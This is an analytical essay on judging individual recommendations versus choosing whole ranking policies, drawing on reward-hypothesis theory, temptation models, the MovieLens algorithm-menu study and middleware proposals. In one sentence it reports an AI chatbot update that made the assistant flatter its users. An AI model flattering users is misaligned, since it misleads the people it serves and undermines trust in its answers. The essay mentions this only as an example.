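# Letting Users Choose Among Whole Ranking Policies Instead of Judging Individual Outputs

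## The difference between judging an output and judging a policy

Social media feeds, video sites and AI assistants adjust their output to users' reactions, most of which concern one item at a time, such as a click on a post or a thumbs-down on an answer. Suppose a woman opens her feed each morning and clicks on any angry political post to read the replies. The software counts each click in favour of such posts and shows her more of them. Suppose she is then shown a week of this feed beside a week of a calmer one, is asked which she would like from now on, and chooses the calmer one. Both responses can be sincere, because she was reacting to single posts when she clicked and comparing whole feeds when she chose. A company that records only her clicks may build her a feed she would not choose.

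Real people behave in roughly this way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. When asked to put together a feed for an imagined user, the participants produced one they found more satisfying than a comparison feed that maximised engagement, measured by activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. The study doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers left out people who did not show it. They had participants choose for someone else to discourage them from picking whatever would make them look good, but people may well be stricter when choosing for others than for themselves.

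### Outputs, policies and preferences

A policy is a rule that gives an output for every situation. A feed's ranking algorithm is one kind of policy, which we call a ranking policy. The situation is a particular person opening the app at a particular moment with certain posts available, and the output is the post or ranked list that appears. An AI model together with its instructions is also a policy. The situation is the conversation so far, and the output is the next answer. In symbols, a policy π maps a situation x to an output y = π(x).

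An output-level judgement is feedback on one output, given either deliberately (a rating) or through ordinary behaviour (a click). A system that learns from such feedback estimates a score r(x, y), the worth of output y in situation x. A policy-level judgement is a choice between policies or an assessment of one as a whole. It compares V(π₁) with V(π₂), where V(π) is the worth to the person of living with policy π. Users of the film website MovieLens made such judgements when they could switch the algorithm that recommended films to them. Users can also shape a policy themselves instead of picking one from a list. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets them weight the values they want to see more or less of, and reorders their feeds accordingly.

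The scope of an output-level judgement depends on what counts as the output. Someone who rates a list of ten posts considers far more than someone who rates one post, but the rating still covers only today's list, not what the same policy will show tomorrow.

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report when asked, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. The psychologist Tom Stafford gives an example in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*: a man talks at length about his love of classical music, while his listening history shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. People can have both kinds of preference about individual outputs and about whole policies, so this distinction is not the same as the one between clicking on an item and choosing a feed.

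| | About one output | About a whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Rating a post | Answering a survey on which feed one would rather have |
| Revealed | Clicking on the post | Switching to another feed, or quitting the app |

Behaviour is not necessarily the more accurate guide to what people want. Stafford borrows an example from the writer Tom Slee, in which a man at the bottom of a well agrees to pay a friend a million dollars for a rope. His choice shows that he prefers paying to dying, but not whether he thinks the price is fair. Similarly, a click shows that a post attracted the reader more than whatever else was on the screen, but she might have preferred a different set of posts.

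### When judging outputs is enough

Judging outputs one at a time is sufficient under two conditions. The worth of a policy must be the expected sum of the scores of its outputs:

V(π) = E[r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + …]

People must also report r correctly, so that whatever they click on or rate highly deserves its high score. If both conditions hold, and earlier outputs don't affect which situations come up later, a system that picks the highest-scoring output in every situation has also found the best policy, so nobody would need to ask the woman on the train about feeds.

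The first condition is stronger than it looks. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, usually assume something like it, called the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences satisfy it. Four of their requirements are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person must be able to compare any two prospects, and her preferences must not be circular. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both options must not change which one she prefers. For any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the middle one. These axioms guarantee that a single number can measure the worth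 of a whole history of outputs.

Splitting that number into scores for separate steps requires a fifth axiom, which the paper calls temporal indifference. In its simplest version, a coin toss decides which of two histories will happen, and one extra step must be added to the start of one of them. The axiom requires that the person not care which history gets the extra step. Someone who can tolerate one angry post but not several in a row cares a lot, and so violates the axiom.

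### Outputs that interact

A small example makes the damage visible. A feed has ten slots. To one reader an angry post is worth 1 when it is the only one, and a calm post is worth 0.8. Angry posts wear her down in combination, so each pair of them in the feed costs 0.1. Judged singly, an angry post beats a calm one every time, and a system that ranks by single judgements fills all ten slots with anger. Ten angry posts make 45 pairs, which leaves the feed worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. Ten calm posts would have been worth 8. In general, a feed with k angry posts is worth

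8 + 0.2k − 0.05k(k − 1)

and this is highest, at 8.3, when k is two or three.

No fixed score for each type of post can single out that best feed. If the scores add up, the highest-scoring feed is either all angry or all calm, and if the two types tie, every mixture scores the same. Choosing among policies has a limit too, because the reader can only pick from those on offer. If the platform offers only the all-angry feed and the all-calm one, she picks the calm one and gets 8, which is much better than 5.5 but still not the best feed.

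The reader also fails the coin test. Suppose one history is a single angry post, the other is a single calm post, and the extra step is another angry post. If the extra post joins the angry history, the possible results are worth 1.9 and 0.8, an average of 1.35. If it joins the calm history, they are worth 1.8 and 1, an average of 1.4. She prefers the second arrangement, which violates the fifth axiom.

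In theory, output-level feedback can still work. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four classical axioms are enough if the score of a step may depend on everything that came before it. A reader who judged each post in light of the ones above it would give the first angry post 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0.7, and would start to prefer calm posts at the right point. But such scores require complete memory of the history, and a quick click on the fourth angry post probably doesn't reflect much of it.

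### Outputs that change the user

The feed the woman reads today also affects what she will want tomorrow. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe how a recommender system (software that selects items for people) can alter the preferences it is supposed to learn. If engagement is the target, a change in users that makes them engage more counts as progress. A system built to predict what users will do can also become more accurate if the users become more predictable. Other researchers have reproduced this in simulations.

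After a year of angry posts, the woman may score them higher than she did at the start. Each of her judgements could be correct when she made it, but the total has gone up partly because her standards have changed.

Ashton and Franklin don't think a recommender should always leave preferences alone, because people often welcome having theirs changed. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. On their account, whether a change is welcome depends on the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. Someone who watches a film as a guilty pleasure, enjoying it but wishing she didn't, has the same viewing record as someone who enjoys it without reservation. Meta-preferences also tend to be steadier than other preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

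Choosing between ranking policies lets people express their meta-preferences, which is a good part of its appeal. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might shift meta-preferences as well. It therefore matters when people choose, as well as whether they are judging a policy or an output. If a woman chooses the angry feed after living with it for a year, she is judging a policy, but it is hard to say how much the feed shaped her judgement.

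### Judgements that go wrong in the moment

Even where scores do add up, people may not report them correctly, partly because they answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people recruited online train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, the trainers moved a slider between punishment (−50) and praise (+50). The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour so that every trainer saw the same mediocre route in the final run. Trainers whose dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden squares gave the first step of that run an average of +9.8. The same step averaged −18.3 among trainers whose dog had already been taking the mediocre route, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been taking the best route.

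So people praised or punished the same output depending on what the policy had been before. This is reasonable, since a teacher also praises improvement, but a system that treats the slider as r(x, y) will misinterpret it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports a related mismatch when people compare two short stretches of behaviour. Their choices fit better with regret, a measure of how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions, than with the usual assumption that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards.

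The woman on the train has a more familiar problem, impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces it with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest would like more may be right, but the guest may instead be hoping that someone will move the bowl, in which case refilling it would make things worse. The same inference would be safe if the bowl had held salad.

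In their model, a user goes through items one after another, and two parts of her mind affect whether she continues. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, which the paper calls moreishness, an item triggers System 1 and she moves on to the next item without deciding to. System 2 looks ahead, and after each item it still wants more with probability q, the span. While it does, an item has an average value v to it, but every item also takes time that would be worth W if spent elsewhere.

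A visit therefore has two stretches. In the first, system 2 is getting something out of the feed; this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings in v − W per item. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may carry on for a while, p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the two stretches together gives

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

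and a user who expects negative utility stays away altogether.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. With no moreishness (p = 0), utility is 4 and the session lasts two items. Raising p to 0.5 lowers utility to 3 and lengthens the session to three items. At p = 0.75, utility is 1 and the session lasts five items. At p = 0.8, utility is zero and the session lasts six items. If p rises any further, the user quits "cold turkey". A platform that measures only session length would count each increase as an improvement until the user deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks exactly where utility reaches zero.

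The platform in this model wants only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it takes behaviour for preference. An outside service that re-ranked posts by the user's own activity would go wrong in the same way. Maximising engagement does come close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, which is the salad case. But a platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether it is serving salad or chips. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also looking at surveys after a session, the number of people who still visit, and how users react when a suggested break interrupts the feed. The decision to visit at all is especially interesting here, because in the model system 2 makes it. It is a crude judgement of the whole policy, with the present feed and no feed as the only options.

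The model assumes, without arguing for it, that system 2's preferences are what the whole person wants. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and their objection counts against anyone who treats the calm choice as the true one by definition. Still, the assumption is plausible for users who say they regret the time they spend. The problem also extends beyond feeds. A flattering answer is pleasant when the user rates it, as the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would suggest.

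### Caring about the rule itself

Sometimes a person wants a property that belongs to the whole policy and can't be judged from a single output. Suppose a user wants her feed to treat insults from two political parties alike. She is happy if it hides both or shows both, but objects if it hides one party's and shows the other's. Scoring each decision separately can't capture this preference, because the scores would have to contradict each other. For hiding both to beat hiding only the first party's insults, hiding the second party's must score higher than showing them. For showing both to beat showing only the first party's, showing the second party's must score higher than hiding them.

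The example has the same structure as one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which proves that some preferences between policies cannot come from any reward on single steps. Another case in the paper is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such cases do not seem to be isolated. When the researchers drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small artificial environments, they found sets that no such reward could express under nearly all the settings they tried, and found more of them when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Simulations cannot show how often real users have preferences of this kind, but fairness, consistency and a balance of viewpoints would be natural places to look.

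### Choosing the menu in advance

Economists have a precise account of how a choice made in advance can reveal a preference that later choices hide. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer consider a person who in the morning wants to have a vegetarian lunch, but at noon craves a hamburger. She chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish from its menu at noon. If she strictly prefers a menu with only the vegetarian dish to one with both, the hamburger is a temptation to her. Standard theory can't explain this preference, because it assumes that an extra option does no harm if she can ignore it.

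Their formula gives each dish a commitment value u, which is its value to her when it is the only option, and a temptation value t. At noon she picks the dish with the highest u + t. The menu's value is that highest u + t minus the highest t on the menu. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and t = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and t = 5. Alone, the vegetarian dish is worth 10 and the hamburger 4. If the menu has both, she picks the vegetarian dish (10 against 9), but the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, because resisting the hamburger takes effort, which the formula counts as 5. If the hamburger's t is 7 instead, she picks the hamburger, and the menu is worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

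A ranking policy resembles the restaurant in this story because it determines which posts the user will see when she is tempted. If she gives in, her clicks make her look like someone who simply likes angry posts. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, make the same point about a dieter whose choices at the table look like those of someone who favours high-calorie meals, although his choice of menu shows that he is trying to avoid them. The case in which she resists may be more instructive. If she scrolls past every angry post, her clicks show no problem for the system to correct, although she would gladly have the posts gone. Choosing a policy has this advantage only if she chooses before the temptation arises, so the theory doesn't favour a switch of feed that someone makes at midnight, halfway through an argument.

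Not everyone who chooses inconsistently wants to be held to the earlier choice. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by the economist Marco Casari in which people chose between $100 sooner and $110 later. About 65% switched their answer depending on how far off the payments were. Of those, 61.5% chose to commit themselves in advance when commitment was free, but only 17.9% did when it cost two dollars. If such a small fee deters that many people, a few minutes in a settings menu may deter some too. A user's failure to choose the calmer feed is therefore weak evidence that she would not want it.

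### What judging whole policies costs

Policy-level judgements are scarce. Even user surveys, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, yield orders of magnitude less data than observed behaviour, and a person who changes her feed twice a year supplies two data points a year. Feedback can also cover more than one output but less than a whole policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from feedback given at the end of each segment of a longer task, where a segment can be anything from a single step to the whole task. For a feed, a segment could be an evening's session or a week.

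Judging a whole policy also does not show which output was at fault. If the woman on the train abandons a feed after a month, its designer cannot tell whether she left because of the politics, the adverts or one repellent video. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges it as a drawback of asking people to compare complete runs of behaviour. Shorter segments would ease the problem, but the paper uses complete runs, partly because the standard way of simulating judgements on short segments, adding up their rewards, does not match how people judge them.

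Rare failures are even harder to catch. If a policy does something appalling once in ten thousand outputs, a person who tries it for two hundred outputs has about a 2% chance of seeing it. An overseer may therefore learn almost nothing about that failure from her approval, even if it is sincere. Somebody has to examine individual outputs, and probably search for the bad ones.

Nobody can inspect a policy in every situation, so people judge it by a trial, a name or a description. The interface in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* puts a definition beside each slider because users may not know what the values mean. Its sliders also reorder only posts that the platform's own algorithm has already selected, so even a user who turns one all the way down is still choosing within the platform's policy. A label such as "calm" can be enough to make users feel in control, which *Building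 Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) warns is different from having control.

Many users will never open the menu of ranking policies, so they stay with the default, the policy a user gets without choosing. Some of them like it, while others don't know that an alternative exists or plan to look into it later. The platform can't tell these users apart, so it would be a mistake to count them all as supporters of the default.

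## MovieLens: film viewers who could switch the recommendation algorithm

In November 2014 the film website MovieLens gave its users a menu of recommendation algorithms. A research group at the University of Minnesota has run the noncommercial site since 1997. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the site had used a single kind of algorithm for everybody since 2003. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) describes what users did with the menu in its first five months.

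MovieLens ranks films by how much a user is predicted to like them, not to maximise time spent on the site. This makes it poorly suited to studying impulse and regret, but more useful for finding out whether people prefer some ranking policies over others in ways the site could not have predicted.

### The four algorithms

Each algorithm predicts how many stars a user would give each film. The site then sorted the films by

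score = 0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(popularity)

where popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past year, and rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. The researchers included popularity because earlier evidence suggested that people were happier with such lists. The menu gave the algorithms code names from role-playing games, with a few words of description.

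| Code name | Description in the menu | How it predicts a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | "non-personalized" | Takes the film's average rating and adjusts it for how generously the user rates, which leaves the order of films much the same for everyone |
| Bard | "based on movie group point allocation" | Infers the user's tastes from the groups of films she says she likes |
| Warrior | "based on ratings" | Finds films the user has rated that resemble this one in how other people rated them (item-item collaborative filtering) |
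| Wizard | "based on ratings" | Describes every user and every film with 50 numbers and checks how well they match (matrix factorization) |

The Wizard needs a little more explanation. Its 50 numbers for a film might capture something like how violent or sentimental it is, and a user's 50 numbers how much she likes each quality, although the software learns them all from ratings and nobody tells it what they mean. If p stands for the user's numbers and q for the film's, then

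predicted rating = Peasant's prediction + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₅₀q₅₀

The site assigned each returning user at random to the Peasant, the Warrior or the Wizard. Nobody started on the Bard, which was meant for newcomers, but anyone could try it. A notice told users about the menu, and a switch took effect immediately across the whole site. The choice made a real difference to what people saw, since the top 24 films from each of the three starting algorithms, 72 places in all, contained an average of 53.8 different films per user.

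### Who switched, and where they ended up

Of 3,005 users, 748 (24.9%) switched at least once. The median switcher made three changes, enough to look at the alternatives and return to a favourite. One person made 7,296, nearly two-thirds of all the changes logged. By the end, 539 of the 748 had settled on an algorithm other than their first. Their most common choice was the Wizard, followed fairly closely by the Warrior. The Peasant and the Bard were much less popular.

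The starting algorithm affected whether users switched. Those who began on the Peasant were the most likely to switch, and those who began on the Wizard were the least likely. The published figures imply that about 300 of the switchers had started on the Peasant, 250 on the Warrior and 200 on the Wizard. But among switchers, Ekstrand and colleagues found no effect of the starting algorithm on the final choice, so the default seems to have stopped influencing users once they had tried the alternatives.

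Most users never switched algorithms. If the random assignment split users evenly, about 1,000 began on the Peasant and about 700 of them stayed there, even though people who compared the algorithms seldom chose it. The logs recorded switches but not visits to the menu, so a user who read the options and decided to stay looks the same as one who never noticed them.

The Peasant's unpopularity is also hard to interpret, because anyone who opened the menu could read that it was not personalized. People may have rejected the description without disliking the films. The comparison between the Warrior and the Wizard is easier to interpret because both had the same description, although the name "Wizard" may suggest a cleverer algorithm. Users asked on the site's forum what the difference was, but the researchers withheld the answer to protect the experiment.

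Among users with at least a month of data, 83.4% of switchers signed in again a week or more after first seeing the new site, compared with 54.5% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the obvious explanation is that keen users both return more and experiment more with the settings. The random assignment of users' first algorithm allows a better test of whether the algorithm itself brought people back. Among users who never switched, the assigned algorithm made no measurable difference to return visits. That comparison leaves out the people most bothered by their first algorithm, who had presumably switched, but it suggests that return visits can be too crude a measure to detect even the difference between personalized and non-personalized recommendations.

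### Whether the site could have chosen for them

The researchers looked for a way to predict from a user's past ratings which algorithm she would choose. If this worked, MovieLens could assign her that algorithm without offering a menu. For each user with enough ratings, they set aside the five most recent ones from before the study and ran the three starting algorithms on the rest. They measured how accurately each algorithm predicted those five ratings and whether any of the five films appeared among its top 24. They also measured how varied and how popular its recommendations were.

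On average, the Wizard predicted ratings most accurately, followed by the Warrior and then the Peasant, and their popularity with users followed the same order. But once the researchers knew which algorithm was which, none of their measures helped them predict which one a given user would choose. Neither did the age of a user's account, the number of films she had rated or the variety among them. A site that chose its algorithm by average accuracy would have given everyone the Wizard, including the many people who preferred the Warrior.

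So asking people seems to add information that the site did not already have. But choices would also have been unpredictable if users who saw little difference between the Warrior and the Wizard picked one more or less at random. Having people choose again later, with new code names and fresh lists, would show whether they pick the same algorithm, but the study did not do this. Users mostly kept the algorithm they had picked, but people also leave settings alone for reasons other than preference.

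The researchers' test was also fairly weak, since it used simple statistical models and a handful of user traits. Decker and Beel (2025), in *Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems via Meta-Learning on Algorithm Characteristics*, attempted something similar with 15 traits, nine algorithms and six datasets, one of them from MovieLens. Their software tried to predict which algorithm would be best for each user, and was right about 20% of the time, where blind guessing would manage 11%. They scored recommendations by how well the top ten matched what the user went on to rate, buy or play, with 1 as a perfect score:

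| How the algorithm is chosen | Average, six datasets | MovieLens data |
|---|---|---|
| The same one for everybody | 0.131 | 0.284 |
| Predicted from the user's traits | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| The best one for each user, picked with hindsight | 0.282 | 0.616 |

Adding information about the algorithms' source code raised the six-dataset average to 0.147 but barely changed the MovieLens score. The gap between the last two rows overstates the benefit of matching people to algorithms. Part of it is luck, because the highest of nine noisy scores will be high even if the algorithms are equally good. More importantly, the "best" algorithm here is the one that best predicts a person's behaviour, which might not be the one she would choose. In the MovieLens field study, the Warrior put one of the missing films in its top 24 for more users than the Wizard did, but more people chose the Wizard.

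### One list of ten films, or longer use

A year before the field study, some of the same researchers had participants compare lists of ten films from different algorithms and choose a recommender to use in future (Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues, 2014, *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*). Participants' satisfaction with a list predicted which recommender they chose. They were less satisfied with lists that contained more unfamiliar films and more satisfied with varied lists. They had no measurable preference between the two algorithms that MovieLens later called the Warrior and the Wizard.

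In the field study, more people chose the Wizard, which also recommended the least popular, and so probably the least familiar, films. Ekstrand and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. They suggest that unfamiliar films put people off at first but may appeal to them once they have used a recommender for a while. If they are right, people judging a single list can favour an algorithm they would not choose after longer use.

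The two studies compare a policy choice based on one output with a policy choice made on a working website. The participants in 2014 were already choosing a policy, since they had to say which recommender they wanted from then on, but they had very little information. The comparison therefore doesn't quite show that people should judge policies instead of outputs.

The logs don't fit this explanation well, however. The median switcher first changed algorithms within ten minutes and last did so within 18 hours. Between switches in the same session, the median user viewed one page, and a page of recommendations held 24 films. 63% of switchers did all their switching in one session. Many of these choices were therefore based on about two dozen films per algorithm, which is more than ten but still not long experience. The 44.1% who switched only in their first session did come back for a median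 of two more sessions. They could have switched again then but didn't, which is some evidence that they were content.

Users' long experience with the Warrior's method may explain the result better. The study covered only existing users, with a median account age of 1,653 days (about four and a half years) and a median of 354 ratings. MovieLens had used the Warrior's method throughout that time, so these users had probably already seen, watched or rejected many of its suggestions. The Wizard's list differed more from the Warrior's than the Peasant's did. Its unfamiliar films could have looked attractive to them at first glance, without a long trial of the Wizard. New users might have reacted more like the participants in 2014.

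The evidence on novelty is weak. It comes from comparing three algorithms, and the one that recommended the least popular films also predicted ratings most accurately, so either property might have attracted people. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people chose an algorithm for its novelty. A much more informative experiment would give people two weeks with each algorithm, in random order, and then ask them to choose.

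### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a similar scale. MovieLens kept the menu. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella et al., 2023) reports interviews with 17 active users of the site. One had switched algorithms because their recommendations had become too narrow. Another thought the site was transparent because users could switch algorithms and compare the results.

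Ekstrand and colleagues hoped that users would one day blend and fine-tune algorithms instead of switching between them. MySky later let people do this with the ranking of their feeds. Sun and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea in late 2022. For six weeks, some of their 1,859 users had an extra row of deliberately varied recommendations, others had a similar row with a five-step slider for how varied it should be, and the rest had neither. Users with the slider used it less than once each on average. The researchers concluded that users were more satisfied with the ready-made row than with the slider, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 219 people answered the survey, and average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.66 with the ready-made row and 3.61 with the slider among users with varied tastes, and 3.44 and 3.32 among the rest. The low use of the slider is more informative,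 and it fits the observation by Kim and colleagues that people often struggle to use such controls and to understand how their actions shape a feed.

A menu of algorithms may matter most to people whom the default serves badly. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025) simulated users with niche tastes and found that those who moved to a recommender designed for them were better served and never moved back. But simulated users know when they are dissatisfied and act on it, and there is reason to doubt that real users do, because about 700 people stayed on the Peasant algorithm.

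*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) is the closest recent follow-up, a small study in which 22 people could switch a film recommender between a personalized ranking and one that mixed in films from a wider range of genres. Over 53 days, participants clicked on 65.37% of the personalized recommendations and 62.07% of the more varied ones, and Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalization when they have the choice. With 1,867 recommendations in total, the gap could easily be chance. Clicks are also judgements of single films, and someone might click a little less on the varied list and still want to keep it. Participants changed their settings 248 times, but the paper does not report which ranking they ended up with.

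## Proposals and laws that let users choose who ranks their feed

MovieLens let its users choose among four algorithms, all written by the site's own researchers. Three proposals from 2019 and 2020 would let people on large social networks choose rankings written by outsiders. Independent services that rank or moderate a platform's content for the users who choose them are often called middleware. European Union law now gives users a much smaller choice, requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling but letting them write the ranking themselves.

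### Three proposals

In *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, proposes that social networks work like email. Email runs on protocols, public technical rules that any company can build on, so someone who dislikes Gmail can move to another provider and still write to friends who stay. Under Masnick's proposal, posts would travel over a shared protocol, and companies, charities and local groups would compete to build the apps and filters through which people read them. One person might use a filter from a civil liberties group and adjust it to show more news about the EU. Another might read everything through an interface built by the New York Times.

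Each user's data would be kept in an encrypted store that the storage company could not read. The user would decide which services could open it, and could revoke their access. To pay for this, Masnick suggests subscriptions, adverts matched to a community's interests instead of a personal profile, deals in which users trade their own data, and cryptocurrency tokens that gain value as more people use the protocol. No company would control the whole network, but a platform that adopted a protocol could still run the most popular app, as long as people didn't leave for a better one.

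In June 2019, Stephen Wolfram, a scientist who runs a software company, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that users choose who ranks their feed. He had thought of the idea about a week earlier, and wanted to leave the platforms' business intact. *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet* (Wolfram, 2019) explains that platforms usually rank in stages. Software first turns every item and user into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar items get similar numbers. It often makes a rough selection next, and then a final program puts the items in order. Wolfram would let users pick a "final ranking provider" for this last step. The provider would receive the features, with enough sample content to work out what they mean, and return an ordered list. Its program would probably run on the platform's computers, to keep private data from spreading to many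 companies. The platform would pay the provider a commission and keep control of the adverts, the app and the menu of providers.

The platform would also keep some less obvious powers. If the platform made the rough selection, a provider could only reorder what was left. The features could also limit a provider, because software typically learns whichever features make its own task easiest. If that task is predicting clicks, the features may contain little information about whether a post is accurate or calm, so a provider that wanted to rank by accuracy might not have the information it needed.

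Wolfram's second idea was "constraint providers", who would write rules for the platform's own ranking to follow. A rule might require equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items on average. The platform would build the rule into the goal it trains its software to meet, in effect running a different ranking policy for each set of rules. This would suit people who care about properties that only a whole feed can have, such as even-handedness, but Wolfram expected it to be harder to build.

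A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called services of this kind middleware, a term borrowed from computing, and proposed them in the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (2020). The group wanted to move the moderation of political content from Facebook, Google and Twitter to competing companies. In *Francis Fukuyama's Proposal to Rein in Big Tech*, an interview on the podcast Capitalisn't, Fukuyama described a heavy and a light version. In the heavy version, the platform only supplies content, and the middleware company decides what the user sees. In the light version, the platform keeps ranking as before, and the middleware adds labels, such as a warning that a claim is disputed. Only the heavy version would therefore give users a different ranking policy. The group did not choose between the two, though Fukuyama expected fierce resistance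 to the heavy version.

It was still unclear who would pay the middleware companies and what data they could have, but by 2024 there was less need to persuade the big platforms to cooperate. That April, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center convened experts to revise the proposal. The foundation's *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* points to Mastodon, Bluesky and Meta's Threads, which had adopted shared protocols to varying degrees and so gave middleware developers something to build on. Relying on shared protocols brought the Stanford proposal closer to Masnick's. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had cited Masnick's paper when he announced the Bluesky project in December 2019, as Masnick (2019) recounted in *Reason*, and Bluesky's feeds became the first large test of the idea.

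### The shared argument

The details differ, but all three proposals rest on roughly the same four claims:

1. A company that ranks everybody's feed has too much power over what people read.
2. Users want different things, so no single ranking suits them all.
3. Competition will produce rankings that serve users better.
4. Users will choose well among them.

In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, Fukuyama says large corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify. Masnick adds that platforms anger somebody whether they remove a post or leave it up. Wolfram's concern is that users put little market pressure on how a feed is ranked, because advertisers are the platforms' paying customers.

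Critics in a 2021 exchange in the *Journal of Democracy* doubted that spreading this power would improve what people read. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, Nathalie Maréchal, and Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan argued in different ways that middleware would not stop toxic content and might make it worse. Fukuyama (2021) replied in *The Future of Platform Power* that neither governments nor companies could legitimately use their power to suppress this danger. His reply rests on a view about free speech, so evidence about feeds would not settle the dispute. Someone who shares that view could support middleware even if many people chose worse feeds than they have now. The first claim is therefore a reason to let people choose, but it isn't evidence that they will like the results.

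### Different tastes and like-minded enclaves

MovieLens offers some support for the second claim. Users who tried the algorithms settled on different ones, and the researchers could not predict which one a user would choose. But choosing how films are ranked is fairly harmless. If people also choose feeds to suit their politics, they may end up in groups where everyone agrees with them.

Masnick replies that most popular filters would leave extremists out, making it harder for them to recruit. He gives the example of Alex Jones, a broadcaster known for conspiracy theories, whom platforms took a long time to ban. His supporters then accused them of political bias. With competing filters, people who distrusted Jones could have blocked him much earlier, while his fans could have kept listening. Masnick also notes that networks for people expelled from Facebook and Twitter had not grown much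 by 2019. He makes a fair point about protecting other users, but competing filters would do little to protect a fan who chooses one that shows him only Jones.

Wolfram argues that someone who picks a narrow feed at least knows it, as a viewer knows which television channel she is watching. He adds that she could ask for a mixture, with 80% of her items ranked in her usual way and 20% by providers with very different views. The technique sounds feasible, but the people with the narrowest feeds may be the least likely to ask for it. Knowing what she has chosen also doesn't remove her feed's effects on other people.

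### Friends' data, costs and payment

The third claim faces the most practical objections. Daphne Keller, a Stanford colleague of Fukuyama's, supports middleware, calling it "a path forward in a neighborhood full of dead ends". But in her contribution to the 2021 exchange, *The Future of Platform Power*, she lists four problems that somebody has to solve first: whether competitors can process huge quantities of platform data remotely, how everyone will get paid, who will bear the cost of curating content, and what happens to the data of users' friends.

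The last problem arises because a feed consists largely of other people's posts. Suppose a man shares photographs of his children with 200 friends, and one of them signs up for an outside ranking service. To rank her feed, the service needs some data about his photographs. She has agreed to this, but he hasn't, and he may never have heard of the company. If 20 of his friends each choose a different service, 20 companies may receive data about his children.

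Wolfram's design would reduce the problem by running the providers' programs on the platform's computers. The platform would then hold everyone's data and control the conditions its competitors work under. Masnick's encrypted stores would give the father control over his photographs, but a service could then rank them only if he gave it access. If many people refused or ignored the request, the service would have large gaps in what it could show. It seems hard to have a ranking service that is independent of the platform, has all the data it needs and receives nothing about people who never agreed to use it.

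Curation is also expensive. Masnick mentions that Facebook had promised to hire another 10,000 moderators and YouTube thousands more. He thinks these costs might persuade platforms to hand the work to others, but small companies would then have to pay for it. If several of them checked the same posts separately, the total cost could rise. They could share filters, as Masnick suggests, but a few widely used filters would then have much of the power the platforms have now.

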